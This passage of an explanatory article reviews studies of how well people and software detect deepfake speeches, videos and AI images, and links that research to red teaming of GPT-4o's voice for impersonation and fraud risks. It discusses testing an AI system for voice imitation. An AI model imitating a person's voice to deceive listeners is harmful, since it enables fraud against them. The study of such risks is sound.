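The third experiment, with 1,006 people, used only cloned voices for the fakes. Accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. Audio accuracy had been 81% in the first experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because participants in the first experiment received feedback and knew the share of fakes. Still, the drop is consistent with the second experiment and suggests that a good cloned voice removes much of the advantage people get from listening. The 65% figure is probably the most relevant one in the study for a model that speaks without showing a face.

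Each person saw 20 speeches, and the researchers also varied the number of fakes from 4 to 16. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy. But as with OpenAI's voice classifier, most of the speeches flagged as fake would be real if fakes were rare. Suppose a viewer catches 72% of fakes and wrongly flags 14% of real speeches, as in the second experiment. If half of all speeches were fake, about 84% of those the viewer flagged would be fake, compared with about 5% if only one in 100 speeches were fake.

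In the fourth experiment, 206 people heard real speeches in either the president's own voice or an actor's and had to identify which. They recognised the actor about 85% of the time from audio alone, but only about 75% of the time when his voice accompanied real footage of the president.

Participants in these four experiments were looking for fakes, which most people aren't doing when they scroll through a feed or answer the phone. In the fifth, the researchers gave 200 people speeches and asked only what came to mind. The fakes again used cloned voices. Three of the researchers then marked the answers that expressed doubt about whether the speech was authentic.

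| Format | Doubts about fabricated speeches | Doubts about real speeches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

With audio, people doubted the cloned voice only slightly more often than the real one. Some may have had suspicions they didn't write down, so these figures could understate how many noticed. But participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it, far more attention than most posts receive.

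### People and a deepfake detector

Software could help when people's own judgement fails. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, first released in 2021 and published in the journal *PNAS* in 2022, Groh, Epstein and colleagues compared 15,016 people with the program that had beaten 2,115 rivals in a deepfake detection contest. The ten-second videos showed unknown actors saying nothing controversial, and only the picture had been altered in the fakes, so viewers could not use the voice or political content to spot them.

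In the first of two experiments, 5,524 people saw a real video beside its altered version and picked the fake. Among those who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the program's contest score of 65%. This comparison favors the people, because the program judged videos one at a time and from a different set.

The second experiment compared people with the program more fairly. Its 9,492 participants judged single videos, including 50 that the researchers also ran through the program. The paid participants were right 66% of the time and the program 80%. Participants then saw the program's estimate and could change their answers, which raised the paid group's accuracy to 73%, still below the program's. Averaging many people's answers to each video was much more accurate than relying on individual answers, and averages that took account of the program's estimates were more accurate than either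 the crowd or the program alone.

On the 40 videos the program judged correctly, seeing its estimate improved participants' scores by an average of 10.4%. On the ten where it was wrong or undecided, seeing the estimate lowered their scores by 2.7%.

Accuracy fell much more on two extra deepfakes of political leaders. The program gave a video of Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of correct answers dropped from 56% to 34% once participants saw this. For a video of Vladimir Putin, it dropped from 70% to 55%. Many participants gave up a correct answer after seeing the program's wrong prediction, even though they could consider whether Putin would say such a thing, or say it in English, while the program could only analyse the picture.

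### AI-generated photographs

Groh's group later studied still images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 50,444 participants. Groh is the last of the paper's six authors, who presented it at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The main set contained 149 real photographs and 450 images from the generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team had made more than 3,000 images and kept the most convincing.

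Participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real photographs. Portraits were harder than most other AI images, partly because a single face against a blurred background leaves few details to check. The researchers sorted the visible flaws into five types:

- anatomical flaws, such as extra fingers or an impossibly long neck
- stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin or the look of a film still
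- functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings, garbled lettering or a sandwich held sideways
- violations of physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions
- social and cultural flaws, such as swimsuits at a funeral

Participants didn't always look for the most common flaws. Among the harder AI images, 59% had a functional flaw and 51% had an anatomical one, but 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws. The comparison is rough because the team used an AI model to sort the comments, which also covered more images.

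The researchers randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen, and accuracy on AI images rose from 72% after one second to 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Unlimited time helped people most with images that had functional flaws. In the earlier video study, people who took longer were slightly less accurate, but they chose their own pace and probably spent more time on the difficult videos. Random assignment makes the photograph study better evidence about the effect of time.

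Human selection made the fakes more convincing. For 39 of the images it had chosen, the team reran the prompt at least 11 times and kept every result. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Anyone who wanted a convincing fake in 2024 therefore had to discard many failures, which made convincing fakes harder to produce in bulk. Groh said in Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test* (2025), "I don't see a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025," though he did expect one of "AI slop".

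### Teaching people what AI can do

Groh thinks the public should learn what generative AI can and cannot do. In his slides, *Countering AI Generated Disinformation on Social Media*, he argues that people who know what is hard to fake can better judge whether a particular picture or recording might be fake, and will know which flaws to look for. His example is the widely shared fake of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket. It looks real at first glance, but the shadow of the glasses is wrong, the ears don't match a verified photograph, and the hand could not hold the water bottle that way.

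He also calls for "perceptual realism audits" of AI generators to find the settings in which their output passes for real. He warns that pointing people towards the wrong flaws can make misinformation more misleading.

His experiments give this view some support, especially the finding about viewing time, but none of them tested a training course. In the fifth speech experiment, participants who saw a blatant deepfake before the speeches expressed doubts about later fakes 7 percentage points more often than the others did, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also doubted real speeches 6 points more often, which was a significant difference. Groh and colleagues take the result as support for educating people about misinformation, but it could equally mean that seeing the blatant deepfake made people more suspicious of everything.

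Visible flaws have also become less useful for detecting fakes since 2024. An AI expert said in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (July 2026) that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, found that detection becomes harder as fakes grow more realistic and show fewer anomalies.

Hany Farid, a leading expert in digital forensics and one of Groh's co-authors on a 2023 paper about generative AI, has begun to fail his own tests, according to a *New York Times* profile summarised in PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). "I feel like I'm going blind," he said. His research has found that most people can no longer tell real photographs, videos or voice recordings from AI-made ones. He says in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that some deepfakes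 now get past the detection tools he built.

Farid still trusts his forensic analysis, but it takes time, and he estimates that the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds. Groh's advice to look a few seconds longer can't help viewers much if an expert can no longer spot fakes by eye.

Another 2026 result is weaker evidence about current AI, though it looks just as discouraging. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida had 2,203 students rate 200 faces. The students caught only 31% of the fakes and were right 49% of the time overall, while the better of two detection programs scored 97%. People did better than the programs on videos, where 1,901 other students were right 63% of the time and the better program 49%. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator, and the videos came from the same contest collection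 that Groh had used years earlier. The students' 63% is close to the 66% in Groh's study, so it mostly confirms how well people detect older deepfakes.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also found that students with higher digital literacy scores were no better at spotting either kind of fake. This doesn't directly test Groh's proposal, because the questionnaire asked how well people understood terms such as "phishing" and "tagging", and someone can know those terms without knowing how well a machine can copy a voice.

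The evidence from 2026 counts more heavily against Groh's advice to look for visible flaws than against his advice to learn what AI can do. A list of flaws may be out of date by the next generation of software. Knowing what AI can do is still useful, but much of that lesson is now that a convincing picture or voice proves very little. People then need other evidence, such as who first published a recording and whether anyone has confirmed it. Zhu similarly advises people in University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* to question what they see and "look for evidence to support it".

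### How this work fits red teaming

The link between this research and Groh's testing of GPT-4o is inferred, but the timing is consistent with it. Groh and colleagues had included the result on cloned voices in a January 2024 version of their preprint, about two months before the testing began, so OpenAI could have read it when choosing testers. The main phase of the photograph experiment ran from 5 February to 22 June 2024, so Groh's team was collecting data on AI images during almost all of OpenAI's testing.

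The research would have given him a good idea of where to look for problems. He knew that a cloned voice is harder to detect than an impressionist's, that people rarely question audio unless prompted, and that real footage can make a false voice more believable. A tester who knew this might worry more about how a short clip of GPT-4o would sound to someone who wasn't expecting a machine than about how it sounds to an alert user.

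He also knew how to design a fair comparison. A researcher could test whether GPT-4o's accidental imitations of a user's voice would fool listeners by playing them the real voice and the imitation saying the same words, without telling them which clips were fake or how many. There is no evidence that Groh ran such a test or suggested one to OpenAI.

Red teaming differs from these experiments because a single recording of GPT-4o copying someone's voice is enough to prove that it can happen. Measuring how often people are fooled requires ordinary cases as well as striking ones, and usually hundreds of participants. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement could hardly play recordings of an unreleased model to hundreds of strangers. Like the hand-picked images in the photograph study, red teamers' reports show what a system can do at its worst but not how often it does it.

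The speech experiments apply only partly to GPT-4o. Participants judged clips of about 20 seconds in which famous politicians appeared to speak, and many already knew how those politicians sounded. A GPT-4o user has a live conversation with one of a few preset voices and knows that it belongs to a machine. Whether the voice is real matters more to someone else who receives a recording or a phone call, and that person would have no familiar original to compare with a preset voice.

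The experiments also measured whether people thought a politician had said something, not whether they believed the claim. They don't settle the red teamers' worry that speech makes falsehoods more persuasive, and they reveal little about emotional attachment. Groh's published work is most relevant to the testing for fraud and impersonation, where the harm depends on a listener mistaking a machine's voice for a particular person's.
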